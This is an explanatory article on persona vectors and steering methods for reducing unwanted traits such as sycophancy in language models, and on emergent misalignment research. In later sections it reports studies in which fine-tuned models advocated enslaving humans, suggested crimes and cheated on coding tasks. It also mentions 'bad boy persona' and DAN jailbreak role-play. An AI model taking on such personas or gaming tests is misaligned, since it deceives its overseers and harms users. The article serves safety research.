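# Steering and editing AI personas to prevent unwanted behaviour, and the assumptions about model internals behind it

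## What is persona space, and what does it mean to intervene in it?

Persona-space interventions change a language model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. Researchers look for patterns of activity that accompany a character trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a readiness to invent facts. They then push the model's activity away from those patterns, keep it within limits, or train the model under conditions meant to prevent the trait from developing. Chen and colleagues introduced the central tool, the persona vector, in July 2025, and other groups have since extended it, audited it and developed competing methods. These methods all assume a particular account of how models represent character, and parts of that account are still disputed.

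### Activations, directions and projections

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by running a calculation through a stack of layers, using two kinds of numbers called weights and activations. Training fixes the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. An activation is a list of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token, based on the text so far.

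Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers pass information through the residual stream, a running activation that each layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a channel that does no processing itself. At any point, it is the sum of the token's original encoding and everything the layers so far have added. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the Alibaba model with public weights that Nadaf (2026) uses in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, has 48 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide.

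Two properties of the stream make interventions on it plausible. First, what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so a researcher who adds something at layer 16 can expect later layers to read it. Second, no entry in the list has a special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. Researchers therefore have no reason to expect a single entry to represent sycophancy. They look instead for a direction, a vector in activation space that they take to represent some property of the text or of the model's behaviour.

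The projection measures how far an activation extends along a direction. Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the direction for sycophancy is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and that at some token of a flattering reply the activation is h = (2, 1). The projection is the dot product of the two:

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

So h is the sum of (1.2, 1.6), which is two units of the sycophancy direction, and a remainder of (0.8, −0.6) at right angles to it. The remainder holds whatever else the model is computing at that token, such as the topic and the grammar. An activation of (1, −2) would have a projection of −1.0, which represents the opposite of sycophancy only if zero is the neutral point, and the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that.

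### Many characters and one default

The way developers train language models gives a reason to look for character in their activations. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents by many writers. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting this text well requires modelling the people in it. Their example is a story in which Linda asks a former colleague for a job reference without knowing that he wants the job himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. A base model, which has had only pre-training, can therefore write as any of a great many characters.

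A persona is a character with a consistent set of traits. Its behaviour can vary between situations, as long as the persona and the situation together predict it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and allows that a person may write formally at work and casually to friends while keeping a single persona.

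Developers then post-train the base model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. According to Marks and colleagues, this refines one character and makes it the default, but the model can still write as other characters. They say they are unsure how complete this account is, and in particular whether something other than the Assistant character might also steer the system's behaviour.

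Persona space is the space spanned by vectors that represent the different characters a model can play. To find these vectors, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instruct a model to answer a fixed set of questions as an editor, a jester, an oracle and hundreds of other characters, and average the activations for each character. The Assistant Axis is the direction in this space from the average of the other characters to the model's default Assistant. An activation's projection on the axis measures how far the model is operating as the Assistant at that moment.

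A persona vector does the same job for a single trait. It is the average activation over responses that show the trait minus the average over responses that do not. (There are other ways to find directions, among them the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions.)

### Fine-tuning, and how researchers score behaviour

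Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. Developers use it in post-training, and companies use it to adapt a finished model to needs such as answering medical questions or writing in a house style. But the examples can teach the model more than anyone intended.

In the extreme case, called emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave harmfully in many other contexts. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on code with security holes, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) describes two lessons that the same data can teach, a narrow one to write vulnerable code and a broad one to be the sort of assistant who would deceive a user.

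Researchers mostly measure such things by using a second language model as a judge. A trait expression score is the judge's rating, usually from 0 to 100, of how strongly a response shows a trait. Studies normally have the judge rate coherence too, because pushing a model's activations too hard may produce gibberish, which would score low on sycophancy simply because it is incoherent. Studies also summarise the scores in different ways. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports both the change in average score from steering and the share of responses that score at least 50. These measures can differ. For example, ten responses that each score 45 have an average of 45, but none of them reaches 50.

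Rates of emergent misalignment need the same care. Nadaf counts an answer as misaligned if the judge scores it below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) requires a harmfulness rating above 70 and coherence above 50. These two rules would select slightly different answers.

### Four interventions

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it. This multiple is called the steering coefficient. The table lists two interventions that act while the model is in use and two that act only during fine-tuning. In the formulas, h is the activation, v is a direction, and c or α is the coefficient.

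| Intervention | What happens to the activation | When it acts | What it changes | Does it remain at deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a direction | h − c·v | While the model generates text | Activations only | Yes, it has to run with every response |
| Activation capping | h moves only when its projection leaves a set range | While the model generates text | Activations only, and only those outside the range | Yes, it has to run with every response |
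| Adding a direction (preventative steering) | h + α·v | During fine-tuning | Activations in training and, through them, the weights that the model ends up with | No, but the new weights remain |
| Deleting directions (concept ablation fine-tuning) | h − QQᵀh | During fine-tuning | Activations in training and, through them, the weights that the model ends up with | No, but the new weights remain |

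The toy activation from before, h = (2, 1) with a projection of 2.0, shows how differently these behave.

Subtracting 3 times the sycophancy direction gives (0.2, −1.4), whose projection onto that direction is −1.0. The intervention lowers the projection by 3 for every token it is applied to, including tokens with no sycophancy to remove.

Capping at a maximum of 1 gives (1.4, 0.2), with a projection of exactly 1.0, and an activation that already sat at 0.5 would pass through untouched. Lu and colleagues use a minimum instead of a maximum, because their direction points toward something they want to keep. With v as the Assistant Axis at length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ as the projection and τ as the threshold, their rule is:

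h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing happens. If it falls short, the rule adds back precisely the shortfall.

Adding the direction with a coefficient of 5 gives (5, 5), and the projection rises to 7.0. Developers push a model toward a trait in this way during training to keep it from acquiring that trait. According to Riché and colleagues, the added vector already supplies the shift needed to fit the training data, so there is less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. Developers then remove the vector. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with subtracting the vector during use, which leaves the weights unchanged.

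Deleting the direction leaves the remainder, (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto that direction is zero. In the general formula, the columns of Q are one or more directions at right angles to each other, so the method can remove several at once. Riché and colleagues apply the deletion both when the model computes its answer and when the training procedure calculates how to correct the weights, so the model has to learn its task without those directions.

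Inoculation prompting, a competing method, adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts and omits that request after training. It follows the same reasoning as preventative steering but doesn't require finding a direction in the model's activation space, so it is a natural baseline for methods that do.

How strongly a coefficient steers a model depends on the length of the vector and the number of layers steered. In the toy example v has length 1, but a persona vector computed by subtracting two averages can have any length. Lu and colleagues scale their steering vectors relative to the typical size of an activation at the layer. Tang and colleagues steer at a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steer at all of them, so a coefficient of 2 can be a far stronger push in one study than in another.

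### Five assumptions

These methods can work as intended only if models represent character in a certain way. Five assumptions describe that way:

1. A trait corresponds to a direction in activation space.
2. The trait's intensity grows with the projection on that direction, and traits combine by addition.
3. The direction causes the behaviour and does not merely accompany it.
4. Prompts and training produce unwanted behaviour through these same directions.
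5. Moving an activation along one direction changes little else.

All four interventions depend on some form of the claim that traits are directions. Together with the claim about intensity and addition, this applies the more general linear representation hypothesis to character. Deletion can rely on a looser form of the claim. Riché and colleagues consider up to five directions per layer, so the trait may spread over a small subspace. A single persona vector has only one direction. If "sycophancy" is really several habits, such as flattery and giving way under pressure, each with its own direction, then the vector is an average of those directions and may fit none of the habits well.

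The assumption about intensity lets a researcher use the coefficient to set how strongly a trait is expressed. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) compares this to turning a slider up or down. Subtracting and adding both depend heavily on this assumption. Capping requires only that, near the threshold, a lower projection on the Assistant Axis means a less Assistant-like state. Deletion doesn't require a scale, but it does assume that setting an activation's projection to zero is harmless. The assumption that traits add up matters when someone wants to correct two traits at once.

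A direction that merely correlates with a trait is good enough for monitoring, but intervening on it won't change the trait, just as cooling a thermometer doesn't cool the room. Intervention requires a causal link, and the kind of link depends on the method. Preventative steering requires the direction to be sufficient, meaning that adding it must produce the trait, or it won't supply any of the change that the training data push the model towards. Deletion requires the direction to be necessary, because a model with a second route to the same behaviour can learn the behaviour by that route. Subtraction and capping fall in between, since pulling back along the direction must weaken the behaviour but need not eliminate it.

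Most of these methods also assume that the directions they use match the changes that cause the unwanted behaviour. Researchers usually extract a persona vector by prompting an ordinary model to show a trait and then its opposite, but the unwanted behaviour may arise from fine-tuning data or over a long conversation. Marks and colleagues hold that prompts and training examples both act as evidence about which character is speaking and shift the same internal representations. Preventative steering with a prompt-derived vector depends on this, because it helps only if fine-tuning would otherwise have moved the model along that vector. Subtracting such a vector after fine-tuning has produced the unwanted behaviour depends on it too. Capping requires a similar assumption, that manipulative prompts and troubled conversations move the model along the Assistant Axis. Concept ablation fine-tuning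 in its original form relies less on this match, since it finds its directions by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning.

All four interventions depend on the last assumption, that little else changes, and the transformer architecture gives some reason to doubt it. Elhage and colleagues note that the components that write to the residual stream far outnumber its dimensions, so different kinds of information have to share space. An intervention could therefore affect factual knowledge, coherence, or safety behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests. The risk varies by method. Subtraction changes the activations at every token of every response, while capping changes only those that go out of range. Preventative steering and deletion don't intervene on activations once the model is in service, but any side effects from training are by then in its weights and can't be reduced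 by lowering a coefficient.

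## How are persona directions found?

All four interventions need a direction, and researchers have three main ways of finding one. They can compare responses that show a trait with responses that avoid it. They can record a model playing hundreds of characters and look for the main differences among them. Or they can compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning changes its behaviour. The first method requires researchers to name the trait in advance, while the last can find a direction nobody had thought to look for.

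### Contrasting two sets of responses

According to Zeng and colleagues, Rimsky and colleagues formalised the contrast method in 2024, and Chen and colleagues then extended it to persona vectors, which they built from plain descriptions of traits. Lu and colleagues applied the extended method to 240 traits. For each trait, a large language model wrote five pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. One prompt in each pair tells the model to show the trait, and the other tells it to do the opposite. For impoliteness, one prompt tells the model to reply harshly with no softening, and the other tells it to be courteous even when giving its true opinion. The model under study then answers questions under both prompts. The questions don't ask for the trait, so it has to show up in answers about ordinary subjects.

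Models don't always follow the prompt, so a judge model gives each response a trait expression score. Lu and colleagues kept a trait only if at least ten matched pairs differed by 50 points or more. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* instead filtered individual responses, keeping only those that scored above 50 for both coherence and the intended behaviour.

The rest is arithmetic. For each remaining response, the researcher averages the activations at a chosen layer over all the tokens of the response. The persona vector is then:

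v = (mean over trait-showing responses) − (mean over trait-avoiding responses)

Suppose three flattering responses have average activations of (5, 6), (3, 4) and (4, 5), and three frank responses to the same questions have (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The flattering mean is (4, 5) and the frank mean is (1, 1). Subtracting the frank mean from the flattering mean gives (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 to scale it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), the toy sycophancy direction from the previous section.

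Now suppose the model once gave a frank answer despite the instruction to flatter, with an activation of (0, 1). If no judge discarded that answer, the flattering mean would fall to (3, 4) and the persona vector would become (2, 3). The vector would point in almost the same direction but be more than a quarter shorter, so the same steering coefficient would give a weaker push.

Subtraction works because both sets of responses answer the same questions, so the topics and grammar they share mostly cancel out. But any other consistent difference between the sets stays in the vector. If flattering replies also tend to be longer and use more exclamation marks, the vector will partly reflect length and punctuation too.

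The EPFL group tested whether their vectors were specific to the trait. They steered with random directions, and with vectors built from the same responses after shuffling the labels "trait-showing" and "trait-avoiding". Neither kind raised trait scores much, while the real vectors had effects three to ten times as large. The shuffled vectors are the more useful comparison because they come from the same text. But they can't rule out the exclamation-mark problem, because the correct labels separate the responses by punctuation as well as by flattery.

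The same group tested how much a vector depends on the choice of judge and prompts. They compared vectors using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after both are scaled to length 1. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. When they replaced OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, each of their four persona vectors (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the original version.

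Changing the prompts mattered far more. The group extracted "evil" vectors from three kinds of text: descriptions of a character, dialogues and short stories. Each pair of vectors was more than 60 degrees apart (a cosine below 0.5). They were still related, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine near zero. The vectors also mostly worked across formats, although the dialogue vector had no statistically significant effect on stories. But they brought out different kinds of evil. The description vector produced more retaliation by people with wounded pride, while the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of an ideal and very little sadism. "The evil vector" is therefore shorthand for the vector that one set of prompts yields, and a trait may have several usable vectors.

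Agreement between two judges doesn't prove that either is right. Human raters agreed with GPT-4.1-mini about 91% of the time, but they were tested only on easy comparisons, in which the model had scored one response below 20 and the other above 70. The test left out responses scored near 50, the filter's cutoff.

### Mapping many characters

Lu and colleagues also studied how characters differ in general, using three models with public weights: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (27B means 27 billion weights).

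Lu and colleagues drew up a list of 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, which also wrote five system prompts for each role. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 responses per role. A judge then sorted the responses into full role-play, partial role-play (the model takes on some of the role but still calls itself an AI) and no role-play. The researchers computed a role vector for each kind of role-play with at least ten responses, so one role could yield two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". Each role vector is an average of activations at the model's middle layer. They subtracted nothing at this stage, since roles such as librarian or ghost have no obvious opposite. This gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

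They used principal component analysis to find the main differences among the vectors. This method first subtracts the average of all the vectors, leaving only the differences between roles. It then finds the direction along which the roles are most spread out, which is the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. The variance a component explains is the spread along it, measured by squaring the distances from the average.

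For example, four roles might have these positions once the average is subtracted: reviewer (4, 0), ghost (−4, 0), teenager (0, 1) and swarm (0, −1). The squared distances add up to 16 + 16 = 32 along the horizontal direction and 1 + 1 = 2 along the vertical. The first component is therefore the horizontal direction, and it explains 32/34, or 94%, of the variance. A researcher could describe these four roles fairly well with one number each.

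The real sets of roles were less tidy but still fairly simple. Explaining 70% of the variance among roles took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama, out of several hundred in each.

Components can't be compared directly across models, because the models' activations have no common coordinates. Lu and colleagues instead measured how closely each role aligned with a component in each model, then correlated these measurements between models. For the first component, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant are at one end, and roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan are at the other. The second component correlates at 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, where it runs roughly from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers, but Gemma's second component correlates with theirs at less than 0.61. The third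 components have even less in common.

The figure of 0.92 shows that the three models arrange this cast of roles in much the same way. But all three played the same roles under the same instructions, so a different cast might produce a different first component. If a list mixes auditors with oracles and ghosts, the gap between them may inevitably be its largest difference. Lu and colleagues accept that their list is probably incomplete and suspect that it misses some dimensions of persona. They repeated the analysis with vectors for 240 traits and found a similar first component, with traits such as conscientious and calm at one end and flippant and bitter at the other. This is some reassurance, although the two lists aren't fully independent, because Claude Sonnet 4 helped to write both.

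Across 18,777 Assistant responses from a public collection of chats, the components of persona space also explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses. Some of the variance within persona space may also reflect things other than character, since other information can lie along the same directions.

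To locate the default Assistant in this space, Lu and colleagues recorded 1,200 more responses, giving the model either a neutral instruction, such as "Respond as yourself", or none. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles on the first component, the Assistant was only 0.03 from one end. On the other nine of the top ten components, it was much closer to the middle, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end.

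This led them to define the Assistant Axis directly, with a version of the contrast method:

Assistant Axis = (mean activation as the default Assistant) − (mean of the fully role-playing role vectors)

Lu and colleagues computed the contrast direction at every layer. Its cosine similarity with the first component is above 0.60 at all layers in all three models, and above 0.71 at the middle layer. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the two directions are closely related for a space this large, but they aren't interchangeable. In an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, the first component didn't clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the contrast definition, and use it to track drift in long conversations and to cap activations. They also warn that a single line is probably too simple a description of the Assistant,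 and that some of its character may be stored in the weights without showing up in the activations.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on insecure code or on bad advice in narrow fields such as car maintenance. They couldn't explain the behaviour, so they used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside the fine-tuned models.

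The autoencoder approximates each activation by a sum of entries, called latents, from its dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one latent, and each a is how active that latent is at the current token. "Sparse" means that nearly all the a's are zero for any given token. Training doesn't specify what each latent should represent. The network learns directions that let it rebuild activations from a few latents, and people work out afterwards what each latent seems to track. Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They used text from the model's pre-training data because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pre-training.

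They then compared models before and after fine-tuning, a procedure known as model diffing, in four steps:

1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned model on the same 44 prompts, chosen because they might draw out misaligned answers. For each latent, calculate how much its average activity has changed.
2. Rank the latents by how much their activity has increased and keep the top 1,000. Wang and colleagues averaged the increases over nine misaligned models to get a stable ranking.
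3. Steer with each of these latents. Adding its direction to the original model should produce the bad behaviour, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model should reduce it. They adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of responses were incoherent, and kept the ten latents with the strongest effects.
4. Read the documents in which each remaining latent is most active, and work out what it represents.

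The ranking shows only that a latent became more active when the behaviour changed. Step 3 tests for a causal link. The names come last and are the least certain part, because they depend on people, with help from another OpenAI model called o3, noticing what the example documents have in common. The latent with the most influence over misalignment was named "toxic persona".

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew about the behaviour, a judge model could detect it reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief enough that the dictionary still fitted the changed model. To see how much depended on knowing what to look for, they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts. The latents that mattered most were still among the top 100. But the steering test requires a way to score the bad behaviour, and they don't know how well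 it could work without one.

This method can miss some changes in the model. Longer fine-tuning could create representations that the dictionary lacks, and Wang and colleagues suggest that finding these might require crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from both models at once. Ranking latents by how much their activity increased would also miss any whose activity fell, for instance if fine-tuning had weakened a safeguard. Training such a large dictionary takes a lot of work, whereas the contrast method needs only some prompts and a judge. Wang and colleagues still report making faster progress with the dictionary than with simpler methods.

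### When the directions form

Wang and colleagues expected the important representations to form in pre-training, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* provides direct evidence for this. The study, by a group at EPFL, mainly used OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have released checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from many points in its training. The group chose 17 checkpoints, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens into training.

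A base model hasn't learned to follow system prompts, so the group adapted the contrast method. They gave the model a description of a character called Alex, either malicious or kind, and had it continue a sentence, such as one about Alex finding a neighbour's wallet full of cash.

Working persona vectors appeared after 0.22% of pre-training. They may exist earlier, but the method can't detect them until the model writes coherently enough to pass the filter. Steering towards "evil" reached roughly its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while the "humorous" trait had barely emerged by the end.

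Vectors from early checkpoints could also steer the finished chat model, so post-training hadn't replaced these directions with new ones. However, the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, and most of the change happened early in pre-training. A replication on another model, Apertus-8B, gave more mixed results. Its persona vectors were present at the first available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pre-training, and most of the early ones could steer the chat version. But "evil" vectors from before 13 trillion of the model's 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on it.

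Lu and colleagues found a similar continuity between the base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B (the instruct version is post-trained to follow instructions). The first three components of persona space had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 between the two versions. This evidence is limited because the base model processed responses generated by the instruct model instead of generating its own. The result therefore shows that both versions represent the same role-play in nearly the same way, but not that the base model would play those characters similarly when generating its own responses.

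A second experiment avoids that weakness. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to", with 400 completions at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant end made the completions describe supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, more often, and people with a religious calling less often. So before post-training, the axis already represented something like a helpful human. Lu and colleagues conclude that the association with being an AI came later.

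### What 53 traits revealed

Most work on persona vectors covers only a few traits, so it is hard to tell whether sycophancy and evil are typical traits. Zeng and colleagues used the contrast method on 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The traits covered a therapist's manner, general personality and style, primary-school teaching, and work as an agent (a model that carries out tasks with some independence).

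Each trait was scored without steering, then with the persona vector added at increasing strengths, and the gain at the maximum was recorded. A trait was called natural if it already scored at least 70 and gained no more than 10 points. A steerable trait scored below 70 and gained at least 10. An intractable trait scored below 70 and barely changed, or the method failed to produce a usable vector for it.

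| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus "evil", for which extraction failed |
| Teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Both models express by default what their developers would want from an assistant. All nine agent traits, including resourceful, collaborative and ethical, were natural in both, as were patience and gentleness in teaching. Zeng and colleagues asked a psychologist, who hadn't seen the results, which therapist traits were desirable. The answers matched the models' defaults on 16 of 17 traits. The exception was an exploratory stance, which was steerable in both models and which the psychologist thought desirable only in moderation. However, only one expert judged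 the traits.

The behaviours that the models normally suppress were the easiest to bring out. Exaggeration was the easiest in both models. The top five also included impoliteness and inventing facts in Qwen3-8B, and sycophancy and excessive validation in gpt-oss-20b. This suggests that a model can have a trait even if it scores low on it in ordinary use.

Resistance to extraction was mostly confined to general traits in gpt-oss-20b. The clearest case was "evil", where the model refused to write the malicious responses that the contrast method needs, so there was nothing to average. Zeng and colleagues could still obtain a working vector from a less restricted relative of the model, so the failure came from the extraction method and didn't show that the direction was missing. This limits safety work, because the traits that most need study are often the ones a well-trained model refuses to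 act out.

The labels are less precise than they look in the table. Moving the 10-point cutoff to 5 or 15 changed the label of up to ten traits per model. A trait that starts above 70 can gain less than 30 points, so natural traits may appear stable partly because of the scale's upper limit. In Qwen3-8B, the unsteered score alone could predict the label of 49 of the 53 traits, so the division between natural and steerable traits depends mainly on how the model behaves without steering.

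Another concern is that the judge was gpt-oss-20b, so it graded its own responses. In a check on a third model, its scores followed a similar pattern to GPT-4.1-mini's, but the check covered only three traits. Unlike the EPFL group, Zeng and colleagues didn't compare their vectors with random ones, so some of the gains could come from disturbing the model in any direction. They also didn't systematically test negative coefficients, so their results show which traits steering can increase but not which it can reduce.

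## Does unwanted behaviour come from a persona the model already contains?

Zeng and colleagues showed that a persona vector can bring out traits a model normally suppresses. But nobody adds a vector in ordinary use, so this result doesn't explain where unwanted behaviour comes from. Most persona-space interventions rely on the assumption that bad training data acts through the same directions inside the model as prompts. Emergent misalignment is a good test of this assumption, because the harmful behaviour extends so far beyond the training examples that something inside the model must connect that behaviour to the examples.

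### How bad answers spread

In the insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues, 6,000 coding examples were enough to make GPT-4o advocate enslaving humans.

Wang and colleagues found that the same thing happens when the training data contains no code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer caused misalignment, slightly more so with the subtle errors, while fine-tuning on the correct answers didn't. When a user asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

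Some of Wang and colleagues' other results hint that the training drew on something already in the model. A version of GPT-4o without any training to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect isn't simply a loss of safety training. Rewarding o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers also caused broad misalignment. This was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader returns only a score. A score carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so they infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

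Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and in that text some of the retrained ones mentioned a "bad boy persona" or DAN, a character from a well-known prompt for getting around safeguards. This is the most literal evidence of a persona, but it reveals little about the mechanism, because what a model writes about its reasoning may not match the computation behind it.

### A latent for toxic characters

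Of the ten latents that Wang and colleagues singled out in GPT-4o, the "toxic persona" latent controlled misalignment most strongly. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activates when users try to bypass safeguards by giving the model a character to play.

Adding the latent's direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less misaligned.

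The latent also worked as a detector, since the change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. This result is less impressive because Wang and colleagues had already used nine of those misaligned models to rank the latents.

They also mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the toxic persona latent became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad and misalignment scores were still zero. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, although other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

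A developer could use the latent as an early warning. But these results also show that its activity can rise with no visible change on the standard test, so a more active toxic persona doesn't necessarily mean the model is misaligned.

### The argument for an existing persona

Wang and colleagues explain their findings with a causal story, which has four steps:

1. In pre-training, the model learns to represent many characters, including malicious and sarcastic ones.
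2. Such characters are more likely than the default Assistant to give the bad answers in the fine-tuning data.
3. Fine-tuning favours any change that makes those answers more probable, and strengthening an existing character does so.
4. The character has other habits too, and these appear in answers to unrelated questions.

Marks and colleagues make much the same argument, treating each training answer as evidence about the Assistant's character. They ask what sort of character would give that answer to the question, and predict that training on it will make the Assistant more like that character. The idea also applies to traits other than malice. One model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the 19th century.

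Such evidence could build up quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant is honest, and that a malicious programmer leaves a security hole ten times as often as an honest one. Each insecure example multiplies the odds of malice by ten. After three examples, the odds are 1,000 to 99 in favour of malice, a probability of about 91%.

By the same arithmetic, the examples support ignorance as much as malice, because an honest programmer who knows nothing about security would write the same code. The more likely explanation is therefore whichever was more plausible to begin with. The argument is incomplete because the persona account doesn't include those starting odds.

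The claim that models learn characters in pre-training has good support. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, the EPFL group found that persona vectors from early in pre-training could still steer the finished model. The group also tracked the vectors through each stage of post-training, which mostly weakened the traits. Most of this weakening happened during DPO, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar continuity for emotion, with simple classifiers detecting emotional content as accurately from the activations of base models as from those of instruction-tuned models. Neither study shows that harmful fine-tuning makes use of these representations from pre-training.

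Evidence for that step is less direct and comes partly from how easily the misalignment can be reversed. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated it in a GPT-4o model that had been misaligned by training on insecure code, by fine-tuning the model on just 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.5%, although the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. This fits the idea that the bad character and the bad coding habit are partly separate. But one would expect a quick recovery after any shallow change to the weights, whether or not it involved a persona.

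The search method is also biased towards the persona account, because a dictionary built from pre-training text may have no entry for a mechanism that fine-tuning created. Steering the original model shows that the toxic persona direction could already produce harmful answers, but not that it was the main cause of them in the fine-tuned models. Marks and colleagues raise the related concern that representations inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones. Researchers would then find mostly inherited representations, even if new ones mattered just as much.

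### A replication in four models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four models with public weights. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field. Comparing the two copies with each other, rather than with the original model, removes changes caused only by training on text from that field.

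Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in all four models. Latents for refusal, safety guidance and the assistant's identity became less active. Most of the latents that changed had no obvious connection to alignment, so the researchers read the descriptions and picked about 30 per model that looked relevant. They then added each one to a well-behaved model at several strengths. The table gives the highest share of misaligned answers they reached with no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

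| Model | Latents chosen | Latents that induced misalignment | Strongest latent | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

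The latent that reached 62% is similar to OpenAI's toxic persona. It activates on attempts to switch the assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. With this latent added, Gemma 3 called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, though it sometimes described them as hypothetical. The 62% rate is the highest from many combinations of latent and strength, scored on only eight questions with 30 answers each, so the same setting would probably produce a lower rate on new questions.

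Steering with randomly chosen latents had little effect of this kind. The researchers drew 50 at random from the latents that fine-tuning had changed most. The highest misalignment rates for these averaged 0.06% in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, against 4.6%, 2.2% and 3.3% for the latents chosen by description. The chosen latents' averages are low because only a fifth of them induced any misalignment. Still, what a latent seemed to represent helped to predict its effect. There are no corresponding averages for Gemma 3, the model with the 62% result.

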